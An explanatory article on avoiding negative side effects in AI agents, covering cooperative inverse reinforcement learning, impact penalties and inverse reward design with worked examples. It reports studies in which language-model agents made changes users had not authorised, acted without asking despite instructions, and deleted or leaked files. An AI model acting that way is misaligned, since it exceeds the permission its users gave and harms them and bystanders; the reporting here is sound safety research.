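# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and multi-agent transparency as ways to reduce negative side effects

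## What is a negative side effect, and whose interests decide?

A negative side effect is harm that an artificial agent does to its surroundings while carrying out a task, and that its stated objective neither specifies nor penalises. The standard example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, and the straight route is quicker, it will probably knock the vase over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses this example to present side effects as one of five practical research problems in preventing machine-learning accidents. It suggests that such damage matters because it goes against other people's interests, and it names two remedies that fit this view. The first is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent learns what a person wants while working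 with that person. The second is to build agents whose goals an observer can easily work out from their actions, a property the paper calls goal transparency.

Negative side effects already occur outside the laboratory. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar collected several cases in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. A self-driving car that drives through puddles at full speed saves its passenger time but soaks pedestrians.

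Software agents cause side effects too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers at Macao Polytechnic University and three other institutions gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer's email. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this; on unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. The researchers built every task around a trap, so these rates should not be read as estimates for ordinary office work. However, a model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1% of runs), but DeepSeek V3.2 made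 unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

### Why a designer cannot list every vase

A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket, damage the walls or bump into someone, and each needs its own penalty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls writing out all such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle". *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) connects this practice to the frame problem, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged. The list of things a robot should leave alone is similarly open-ended.

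More effort at the design stage helps only up to a point. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that agents often work in places unlike the ones where their makers tested them, and that what counts as harm varies between people and cultures. The vacuum cleaner's trouble with hair was discovered only after the product reached Asia. An entry on the list can also cause trouble. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that refused to move. The rule was sensible, but the developers had not known that a car can edge forward and startle the birds, and they later added that knowledge to the system.

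If a reward leaves something out, a robot optimising that reward will damage it for even a tiny gain. Suppose the straight route across the room takes four steps and breaks the vase, the detour takes six, and the robot loses one point per step. The robot goes straight because it scores −4 rather than −6. It would do the same to save a hundredth of a step, because it loses no points for breaking the vase. If the designer had set a penalty of more than two points for breaking it, the robot would have taken the detour. Amodei and colleagues also argue that we should expect changes the reward ignores to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room may already reflect what people want.

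Leike and colleagues built a small version of this problem on a grid. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step, and a box blocks the way. If the agent takes the shorter route, it pushes the box into a corner and cannot get it out again. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts ten points for a box in a corner and five for a box against a wall. Two deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to earn a high visible reward but did badly on the hidden score. The researchers had expected this because neither agent had a way to account for a goal that was not part of its reward.

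### The robot in mathematical terms

Researchers usually describe such a robot with a Markov decision process (MDP). The states of this MDP are the possible combinations of the robot's position, the box's position and whether the vase is intact. The robot has a set of actions, such as a step in each direction, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. A reward function scores states and actions, and there is usually a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or assigns each action a probability. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected total reward.

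In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner knows everything in the MDP except the reward function, watches somebody behave, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. A reward parameter, θ, can represent the unknown part by specifying how much each feature of a state is worth. In the example, θ is the penalty for a broken vase.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL alongside older work in economics. They stress that both face the same difficulty, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A person who walks around the vase may care about the vase or may just prefer to walk on the carpet. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. Large applications are still possible. In the largest published one that Rawat and Rust know of, engineers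 fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, recovering how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Instead of settling on one explanation, a robot can hold a belief, meaning a probability distribution over possible values of θ, and revise it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. For that it needs a model of how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the common assumption that people are noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational": the better an option, the more likely they are to take it, but they sometimes take a worse one. The probability of choosing option c is

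P(c | θ) = exp(β · R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′; θ))

where R(c; θ) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over all the available options c′, and β measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option.

Suppose the robot watches a person carry the box across the room by the six-step detour. Beforehand, it gave even odds to two hypotheses, that a broken vase subtracts no points and that it subtracts ten. With β = 1, somebody indifferent to the vase would take the detour about 12% of the time, and somebody who minds breaking it would take the detour almost always. By Bayes' rule, seeing the detour raises the robot's belief that the person minds from 50% to 89%. If the robot assumes a more erratic person, with β = 0.2, the same detour raises it only to 67%. The robot's inference therefore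 depends on an assumption about people that may be wrong, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference needs richer models of human limitations than this one.

The robot cannot observe θ directly, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot observe part of the state, so it must act on its history of observations or on a belief that summarises them. How much the vase matters can be part of the hidden state, with the person's behaviour as evidence about it. CIRL builds on this approach.

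### From side effects to externalities

Amodei and colleagues argued that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economic term for costs that an action imposes on people who did not choose them. They wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." For example, a robot that airs a stuffy room while carrying the box through it has changed something its instructions never mentioned, but the change doesn't need to be prevented if nobody minds.

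An agent could also seriously harm people who had no say in its task without causing any negative side effects in the strict sense. For example, if someone tells the robot to play loud music at three in the morning, the music keeps the neighbours awake, but it is not a side effect because playing it is the robot's objective.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took up the externality argument and noted that one agent's welcome effect may be another's harm. Their agents receive extra reward according to how well others are likely to fare afterwards, with adjustable weights for how much those others matter. The office benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* instead counts any change outside the user's permission as a violation, even if it hurts no one, and does not count harmful changes that the user authorised. Permission is much easier to check than harm,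 which is a good reason to use it in a benchmark, but it leaves the user alone to decide what counts as a negative side effect.

Amodei and colleagues followed their argument with two proposals, CIRL and a "reward autoencoder", a training scheme meant to produce goal transparency. They described each in a short paragraph and reported no experiments on either. They warned that practical systems were still a long way from modelling people richly enough to avoid undesired side effects in general. They also wanted agents to understand all the other agents around them, including humans, and to avoid harming those agents' interests. This aim is wider than CIRL as they described it, in which one agent works towards one human's goals.

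### Penalising impact, or learning from people

Another approach in the same paper, an impact penalty, needs no model of anyone's interests. It penalizes the agent for changing the environment, whoever the change affects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent's total reward as the task reward minus λ · d, where d measures how far the current state is from a baseline state and λ is the penalty's weight (the 2018 paper uses a different letter). The baseline is often the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. With a suitable λ, the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the two steps saved by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs doesn't outweigh the large reward for making an omelette.

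Two measures of d have become well known:

- Relative reachability, from the same paper, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states, compared with the baseline. A broken vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.
- Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalises any change, up or down, in how much reward the agent could earn under a set of other reward functions. These can be random: in one of their grid environments, five were enough to prevent the side effect.

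*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions. Its method adjusts λ while the agent runs and provides a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

Penalties also have faults, several of which come from ignoring people. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a plate of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner. An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline takes the sushi off the belt, because eaten sushi cannot be returned to that state. A do-nothing baseline removes this incentive, since the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising empowerment, which is how much an agent's own actions determine its future states, measured as mutual information. They noted that empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control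 its environment, not how large the consequences are, so an agent with a single button that cuts the power to a million homes has just one bit of empowerment.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) compares penalties with preference learning. Its method infers what people want from the state of the room when the robot arrives. If fragile vases are intact after somebody has lived among them, that person probably took care not to break them. In the basic vase room, this method and two penalties (relative reachability and a simpler penalty on any deviation from the starting state) all kept the vase safe.

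Another test involved a change that people would welcome. A toy train stops after ten time steps unless it gets a fresh battery. The robot's instructions mention only a purple door, but the owner also wants the train to keep running. Under both penalties, fitting a battery counted as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. The preference-learning robot saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, so it delivered the other battery. It also wrongly concluded that the owner disliked having batteries around, because that explanation fitted the evidence almost as well.

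The result reversed in a room where the vase was far from the owner's route but directly on the robot's. Both penalties protected the vase, and the preference-learning robot walked through it. An owner who minded a broken vase would have taken the same route as one who didn't, so watching the owner doesn't change the odds that they mind. If those odds are even, then by the earlier figures breaking the vase loses five points on average and the detour loses two, so a robot that weighed both possibilities would go around. Shah and colleagues' method instead acts on a single best estimate of how much the owner minds, which was close to zero. The failure also depended on the robot knowing exactly where the owner had started.

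The environments were tiny, with hand-coded features and physics the robot already knew, but the trade-off they expose does not depend on their size. A penalty requires no knowledge of people, but it also blocks changes they would welcome. A robot that learns from people allows those changes, but it can miss harms that their behaviour gave no evidence about.

### Three asymmetries between people and agents

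If people's interests decide what counts as damage, an agent's ability to avoid damage depends largely on what it can find out about those interests. Only the person knows θ. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects its models, when working as agents, to fill in details that instructions leave out while carefully controlling real-world side effects, which amounts to asking them to estimate θ. An agent can learn more about θ by asking the person, but current models often fail to ask. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the system instructions told every model to ask a question when a request was ambiguous, but the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks.

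The agent's designers also decide whose rewards it serves. A principal is a person whose reward the agent should serve, and a bystander is anyone else whom its actions affect. Anthropic uses the word "principal" in its constitution for its Claude models, and applies it to Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. Someone who only receives an email from Claude is not a principal, though the email may harm them. The pedestrian beside the puddle is also a bystander, and an agent that learned its passenger's preferences perfectly would still splash the pedestrian if the passenger did not care.

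An agent may be able to observe side effects that people have no practical way of observing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reports of AI agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, or of exploits that made them do so. In 42% of the reports the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, and users could not reliably recognise what the agent's commands had done. The agents often could not either, so an agent will not necessarily see more than its user does. Even an agent that could see every effect would have trouble learning from people who cannot. A user who never finds out that a password has leaked will not object, and an agent that learns from objections gets no evidence that leaking it was wrong.

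## How does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning work?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a two-player game in which a human and a robot earn the same reward. The human's preferences determine that reward, and only the human knows them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) because they saw two flaws in a simpler plan, in which a robot watches a person, infers their reward function by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and then optimises it.

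Under the simpler plan, the robot would adopt the person's wants as its own. If it learned that someone who walks to the kitchen every morning probably wants coffee, it would wrongly want coffee itself. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches a person's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink the coffee. In CIRL, the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and the human's taste for coffee is a fact that it can learn. It can then make the coffee while the person is washing.

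The plan also assumes that people behave as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. The robot never learns where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long, so it may scorch the pot as a side effect. A person who wanted a useful robot would show it both, and the robot might ask what the steam button does. Ordinary IRL doesn't allow for such lessons, because it interprets everything the person does as an efficient step towards the person's own goal.

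### The rules of the game

Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S is the set of world states. In the room with the vase, a state records where the human, the robot and the box are, and whether the vase is intact.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
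- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions when the parameter is θ.
- P₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together.
- γ is the discount factor.

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Both then receive the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) and see what the other did, and T determines the next state. The robot may base its choices on all the states and actions so far, but not on its rewards, because they would reveal θ.

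The human and the robot share a payoff, which is higher if the robot understands θ. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without an added reward for either. Economists study a related problem, in which an employer designs pay so that a self-interested employee will serve the firm. Unlike the employee, the robot in CIRL has no wishes of its own, so only a lack of knowledge can lead it to act against the human.

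### Why the robot's belief is enough

An optimal policy pair consists of one policy for each player, chosen so that together they earn the highest expected total reward. Finding such a pair is extremely hard (NEXP-complete) for cooperative games with private information in general, because each player has to reason about what the other may have seen and may believe. CIRL is easier because the robot has no private information and the human's only private information is θ.

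Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for the true θ. The hidden states of this POMDP are pairs of a world state and a θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. For example, a room with 200 states and two possible values for the vase gives 400 hidden states.

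The players don't need an actual coordinator, because the announcements depend only on what both players can see. Each player can work them out alone and carry out their own part. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, thought the original proof was wrong or unclear at this step, since the robot cannot carry out a rule meant for the human. In a later proof by Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, both players simulate the coordinator and each executes only their own part.

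In any POMDP, an optimal policy needs only the current belief about the hidden state. Here the world state is visible and only θ is hidden, so some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, plus θ itself in the human's case. Statisticians call such a summary of the history a sufficient statistic. For example, if two different histories leave the room in the same state and the robot 89% sure that its owner cares about the vase, the robot can act the same way after both.

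The reduction leaves the coordinator with many choices, because the human's rule has to specify an action for every θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses among |A^R| × |A^H|^|Θ| combinations, or 177,147 with three actions per player and ten possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this exponential factor. A later section covers larger games.

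Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an apprenticeship version of CIRL with two phases. In the learning phase, the human can give demonstrations. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and gets no more evidence about θ. They prove that the robot should then maximise the average reward function under its belief about θ. If the reward is linear in θ, as in all the examples here, the robot should act as though θ were equal to its mean under that belief.

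The robot with the box loses two points if it detours around the vase. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that breaking the vase loses ten points, and otherwise expects no loss, its expected loss from breaking the vase is one point, so it walks through it. If the chance is above 20%, it goes around. This holds only if the robot will get no more evidence. If it could still ask its owner, it would do better to consider asking.

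### Paperclips and staples

A person who knows that a robot is learning from them should sometimes do the task slightly worse than they could. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with an example about office supplies. The human acts once and can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot then acts once, alone, and can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. For p paperclips and q staples the reward is

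θp + (1 − θ)q

where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot starts with every value of θ equally likely.

In IRL, an expert maximises the immediate reward, so it makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if θ is above 0.5. The expert in this example makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, where all the options are worth the same. If a robot expects an expert and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which it values at 67.5, rather than 50 of each item, which it values at 50. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. It then makes 50 of each, which is still worth 50, because 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

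Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, their own output falls by 0.02 to 1.00, but the robot's rises by 4.1 to 50.

The same comparison works for every θ. Given how the robot responds, the human is really choosing among three totals:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
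|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is at least as good as making staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as making paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, or θ ≤ 51/92. The human should therefore make one of each when θ is in [41/92, 51/92] (about 0.446 to 0.554), whereas an expert would do so only at a single value of θ.

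The robot has no reason to change its behaviour in response. If a human who teaches this way makes one of each, the robot's mean estimate of θ is still 0.5. If the human makes two staples, the estimate is about 0.22, so the robot still makes 90 staples. Each policy is now the best response to the other. Teaching also gives the robot almost all the information it could use. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each when θ is between 0.444 and 0.556, which is nearly the same as the interval in which the human makes one of each.

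However, teaching adds only about 0.27 points to the 69 that the expert and the robot earn together, averaged over all values of θ. The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but not that they usually lose much reward. A NIPS reviewer also asked whether the result arises only because the human and the robot have different abilities, and in this example it does. If the robot could make only the same three bundles as the human, the mixed bundle would never beat two of the preferred item, so signalling a near-tie would gain nothing.

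### Teaching by demonstration in a grid world

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which both players had the same moves, and found a large advantage from teaching. The human steered a robot around a grid while the robot's learning algorithm observed. The robot then started from a random square and had to collect reward by itself. The grid had several landmarks whose influence faded with distance, and θ set how good or bad it was to be near each one. The robot inferred θ with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes the expert is noisily rational.

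The simulated human used one of two policies. The expert collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The instructive human chose the route τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) is the route's total exposure to each landmark, and φ_θ is the average exposure the robot would expect from somebody with the true θ. The first term is the reward earned along the route. The second, weighted by η, penalises routes that would mislead the robot. On a map with two good areas, the instructive human visited both, while the expert walked straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little from the expert beyond that area's location.

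The researchers compared the two on 500 randomly sampled rewards, once with three landmarks and once with ten. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known θ. Hadfield-Menell reports that instructive demonstrations cut average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three landmarks and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten.

The robot's behaviour sometimes improved more than its knowledge of the reward. With three landmarks, the error in its estimate of the reward fell from 9.7 to 1.0, but with ten it fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. So a robot can learn to do well on a map and still be wrong about much of what the person values, and those errors could matter elsewhere.

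How much the robot learns also depends on how rational it expects the human to be, which β controls in the noisily rational model. At β = 0, the robot thinks the human moves at random, so it learns nothing from the moves. If β is very high, the robot expects the human to take the single best route. Many values of θ share the same best route, so the human cannot show the robot which of them is true. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of β, where the robot allows for some variation in what people do and the human can teach it more.

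This experiment had no human participants, and one NIPS reviewer wanted to see results from real data. Another asked whether the expert did badly only because it gave a single demonstration. That is a reasonable concern, because an expert that gave demonstrations from several starting squares might have revealed the second good area without trying to teach.

### Pedagogic people and pragmatic robots

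In the experiments above, the human teaches, but the robot interprets each demonstration as if the human were acting alone. A robot can do better if it takes the teaching into account. People do this with language. A listener who hears "some of the guests have arrived" assumes that not all of them have, because the speaker would otherwise have said so. Researchers call a human "pedagogic" if they choose informative actions and "literal" if they act as if alone. A robot is "pragmatic" if it interprets the human's actions as deliberately informative, and "literal" if it assumes that the human acts as if alone.

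Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out how a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot should play a CIRL game. Their human is noisily rational, but what the human weighs up is the team's future reward, including the effect of each action on the robot's belief b:

P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

Q is the total reward that the team can expect after these actions. The human sees the robot's action before responding, which is why a^R appears in the formula. The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the same formula as its model of the human:

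b′(θ) ∝ P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) · b(θ)

These equations are circular because Q depends on what the robot will believe next, which in turn depends on Q. A solution is a fixed point, where the way the human chooses actions and the way the robot interprets them are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues find one by working backwards from the last step of the game.

One test of this used ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen where a human wants one of several dishes but does not tell the robot which. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, with no spinach. In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad. The human waits on the second turn. Given the same human actions, a literal robot fails to infer that the human wants soup, while a pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach,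 so it switches to soup.

With four recipes, the team made the right dish this often:

| Human's rationality | Literal robot, human acting alone | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gain is small when the human's choices are very noisy, because noisy actions carry little information however the robot interprets them. These humans were also simulated, and they followed exactly the model the robot used to interpret their actions.

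There is some evidence that real people teach like this. Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher who is more likely to choose a demonstration j the more strongly it would convince an observer of the true reward R:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

A higher α means a more deliberate teacher. In two experiments, people's demonstrations matched the model's qualitative predictions. In one, described in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), sixty people moved through a grid towards a goal worth ten points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them two points. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. These teachers were more likely to step on several safe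 colours and to loop back over safe tiles, which gained them nothing on their own route. However, the learner was another person, and people may teach a robot differently.

### Revealing what the task would not show

The coloured tiles resemble side effects because the task is to reach the goal, and the colours determine what harm the learner might do on the way. A person who only wants to reach the goal may cross one colour and reveal nothing about the other two. Teaching gives people a reason to reveal values that they would not show by just doing the task.

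Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and needs to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If both routes are equally short, a literal human who doesn't mind about the grass takes either route with equal probability, and one who does mind always takes the pavement. A robot that starts with even odds, sees the human on the pavement, and assumes the human is literal becomes two-thirds sure that it should keep off the grass. A pedagogic human who doesn't mind always walks on the grass to show the robot that this is allowed. If the robot expects this and sees the human on the pavement, it can be certain that it should keep off the grass.

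The literal robot cannot get past two-thirds in one observation, even if it assumes that the human is perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, proved a general version of this limit. Suppose the true goal has k equally good actions, all of which would also be optimal under one rival goal that has m. If the robot's initial belief in the true goal is b, its belief after seeing one of these actions approaches

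mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

as the assumed rationality grows. For the grass, k is 1, m is 2 and b is one half, which gives two-thirds.

This ceiling can leave a person unable to correct the robot. In the researchers' example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes by adding to two blocks already in place. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. If the human wants the first shape but the robot gives it less than a one-in-three chance, a literal robot builds the wrong shape whatever the human does. It puts a block on top if the human puts one at the side, and at the side if the human puts one on top. A pragmatic robot takes the human's block at the side as a signal for the first shape and completes it.

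Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning solves the whole game optimally when every goal has its own signalling action and the human gives up no reward by signalling. Their proof applies to perfectly rational players, and in many real lessons the human does give up some reward.

Teaching can be worthwhile even when the owner loses points by doing it. In the earlier example, the robot gives a 10% chance to its owner minding about the vase and is about to walk through it. If the owner does mind, they lose 14 points in all when the robot goes straight and would lose six if it took the detour. The owner could first carry a spare box around the vase while the robot watches, which would lose them six points. With β = 1, this would raise even a literal robot's belief that the owner minds from 10% to 48%. The robot would then value the vase at 4.8 points on average and take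 the detour, so the owner would give up six points to save eight. An owner acting as if alone would have no reason to move the spare box, and the robot would learn nothing.

If the owner stays in their chair, a pragmatic robot concludes that they probably don't mind, because someone who minded would have given a demonstration. That conclusion is dangerous if the owner never thought of the vase. A later section covers robots that have the wrong model of a person. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell named people's cognitive limits as one of the main limits on intentional teaching, because nobody can consider every situation a system might meet.

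In principle, a demonstration can convey information about a danger that isn't present in it. Hadfield-Menell constructs a game in which the human, who may like or dislike lava, demonstrates on a map without lava, and the robot later chooses between a map with lava and one without. The human has at least two equally good routes to demonstrate. If the human picks between them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava. But if both players understand that one route means "avoid lava" and the other means "lava is fine", the human can communicate this preference without taking a worse route.

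### What the game takes for granted

The lava signal works only if both players use the same convention, and the game doesn't determine which one, because the opposite convention would work just as well. A robot that assumed the opposite convention from the human would head for the lava exactly when the human had warned against it. Fisac and colleagues give a milder example, in which pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one". People tend to settle on the obvious pairing, but many signals don't have one.

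The optimal policy pair avoids the problem by assuming that human and robot agree on everything before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it is clearly infeasible to program both players this way, so computing the best pair is not the same as solving the game in practice. Hadfield-Menell described a trade-off in a conversation with Filan. A person could use their moves through a maze as a code to spell out their preferences in almost unlimited detail, but a small mismatch in the code could lead the robot to do the opposite of what they want. A robot that learns from ordinary, well-meant behaviour gets less information, but it relies only on people tending to do things they like, and their worst mistakes tend to be rarer.

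The two players may be able to learn a convention. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play the same short game many times. ("Assistance game" is the later, more general name for a CIRL game.) The human's preference may change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. The paper gives each player a separate learning algorithm and proves that over many rounds the pair earns at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms, but the human has to follow a particular one. Unlike the robot in CIRL, the assistant sees the reward after every round, so it can learn that an action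 is harmful by taking it.

CIRL also assumes that both players know P₀, the distribution θ comes from. A NIPS reviewer found this strange and suggested treating P₀ as the robot's initial belief. Either way, someone has to choose it. Filan noted that a learner can recover from odds that are off by a factor of two, but not from a prior that leaves out the truth. If no θ in the set Θ attaches any value to the vase, no demonstration can teach the robot to go around it. With CIRL, the designer therefore doesn't need to know what the vase is worth, but still has to give the robot a way to represent that a person might care about it. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a social network that measures how much people use it but not how much they regret using it.

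The basic game assumes that the human knows θ from the start. A visitor who has never tried tea or coffee does not know which they prefer, and a robot that treated their first choice as a settled preference could keep serving them the wrong drink. Hadfield-Menell and others have since studied a version in which the human learns what they like along the way. The basic game also has only one human, and only that person's reward counts.

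## How does uncertainty about the reward prevent damage?

In CIRL, the robot does not know its owner's reward, but that alone doesn't make it careful. Suppose a robot can take either a detour or a shortcut. The shortcut saves two points but crosses a kind of terrain that the robot's instructions never mention. The robot believes there is a 90% chance that crossing is harmless and a 10% chance that it does ten points' worth of damage. If the detour counts as zero, the shortcut is worth 2 on harmless terrain and −8 on harmful terrain. The robot could handle this in several ways:

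| What the robot does | If the terrain is harmless | If the terrain is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected reward, so it crosses | 2 | −8 | 1.0 |
| Plans for the worst case, so it detours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks first, at a cost of 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Proposes crossing and accepts a free, correct veto | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |

All four robots are equally uncertain, but the one that maximises expected reward crosses every time and does damage on one trip in ten. It acts as though the mean reward were the true one, which is the best it can do if it will get no more evidence. The worst-case planner does no damage, but it gives up a point per trip on average. The robots that ask or accept a veto do better than both because they cross only when the terrain is harmless.

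With a penalty of 0.5 for asking, the robot does better to ask than to cross or detour only if it puts the chance of harm between about 6% and 75%. Outside that range, it is sure enough to act without asking. The robot's estimate of that chance therefore matters as much as its planning rule.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Robots usually treat the reward that a designer wrote as the definition of what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that robots should instead treat it as one source of evidence about the intended reward, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

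In one example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot that she expects to meet only lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible, but she never thinks of lava. On maps without lava, a reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot should not conclude from her reward that lava is safe.

Let w be the written reward, θ the intended one and M the environment the designer had in mind. A robot that optimises w in M will spend some average number of steps on each kind of terrain, and φ(w) lists those averages along with any other features that matter. The model of the designer is

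P(w | θ, M) ∝ exp(β · θ·φ(w))

In other words, designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in M, as judged by what they really want. β measures how good they are at this. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the intended reward:

P(θ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · θ·φ(w)) · P(θ) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) adds up exp(β · θ·φ(w′)) over every reward w′ that the designer could have written.

In the shortcut example, suppose the designer could have written a penalty of either zero or ten for the terrain, and wrote zero. If the terrain was not on the designer's map, both rewards would have led to the same behaviour on the map, so the zero is no evidence about harm and the robot's probability of harm stays at 10%. If the map had the same shortcut across the same terrain, then with β = 1, a designer who considered the terrain harmless would write zero about 88% of the time, and one who considered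 it harmful would do so about 0.03% of the time. The robot's probability of harm would then fall from 10% to about 0.004%.

Z(θ) is hard to compute because each term requires working out how a robot would behave under a different reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of rewards w′ and adds the candidate θ itself, which they found helped. The other sums over the routes the robot could take instead of over the rewards the designer could write. This amounts to running ordinary IRL on β imagined demonstrations of the behaviour that w produces in M. β is larger when the robot assumes the designer is better at writing rewards.

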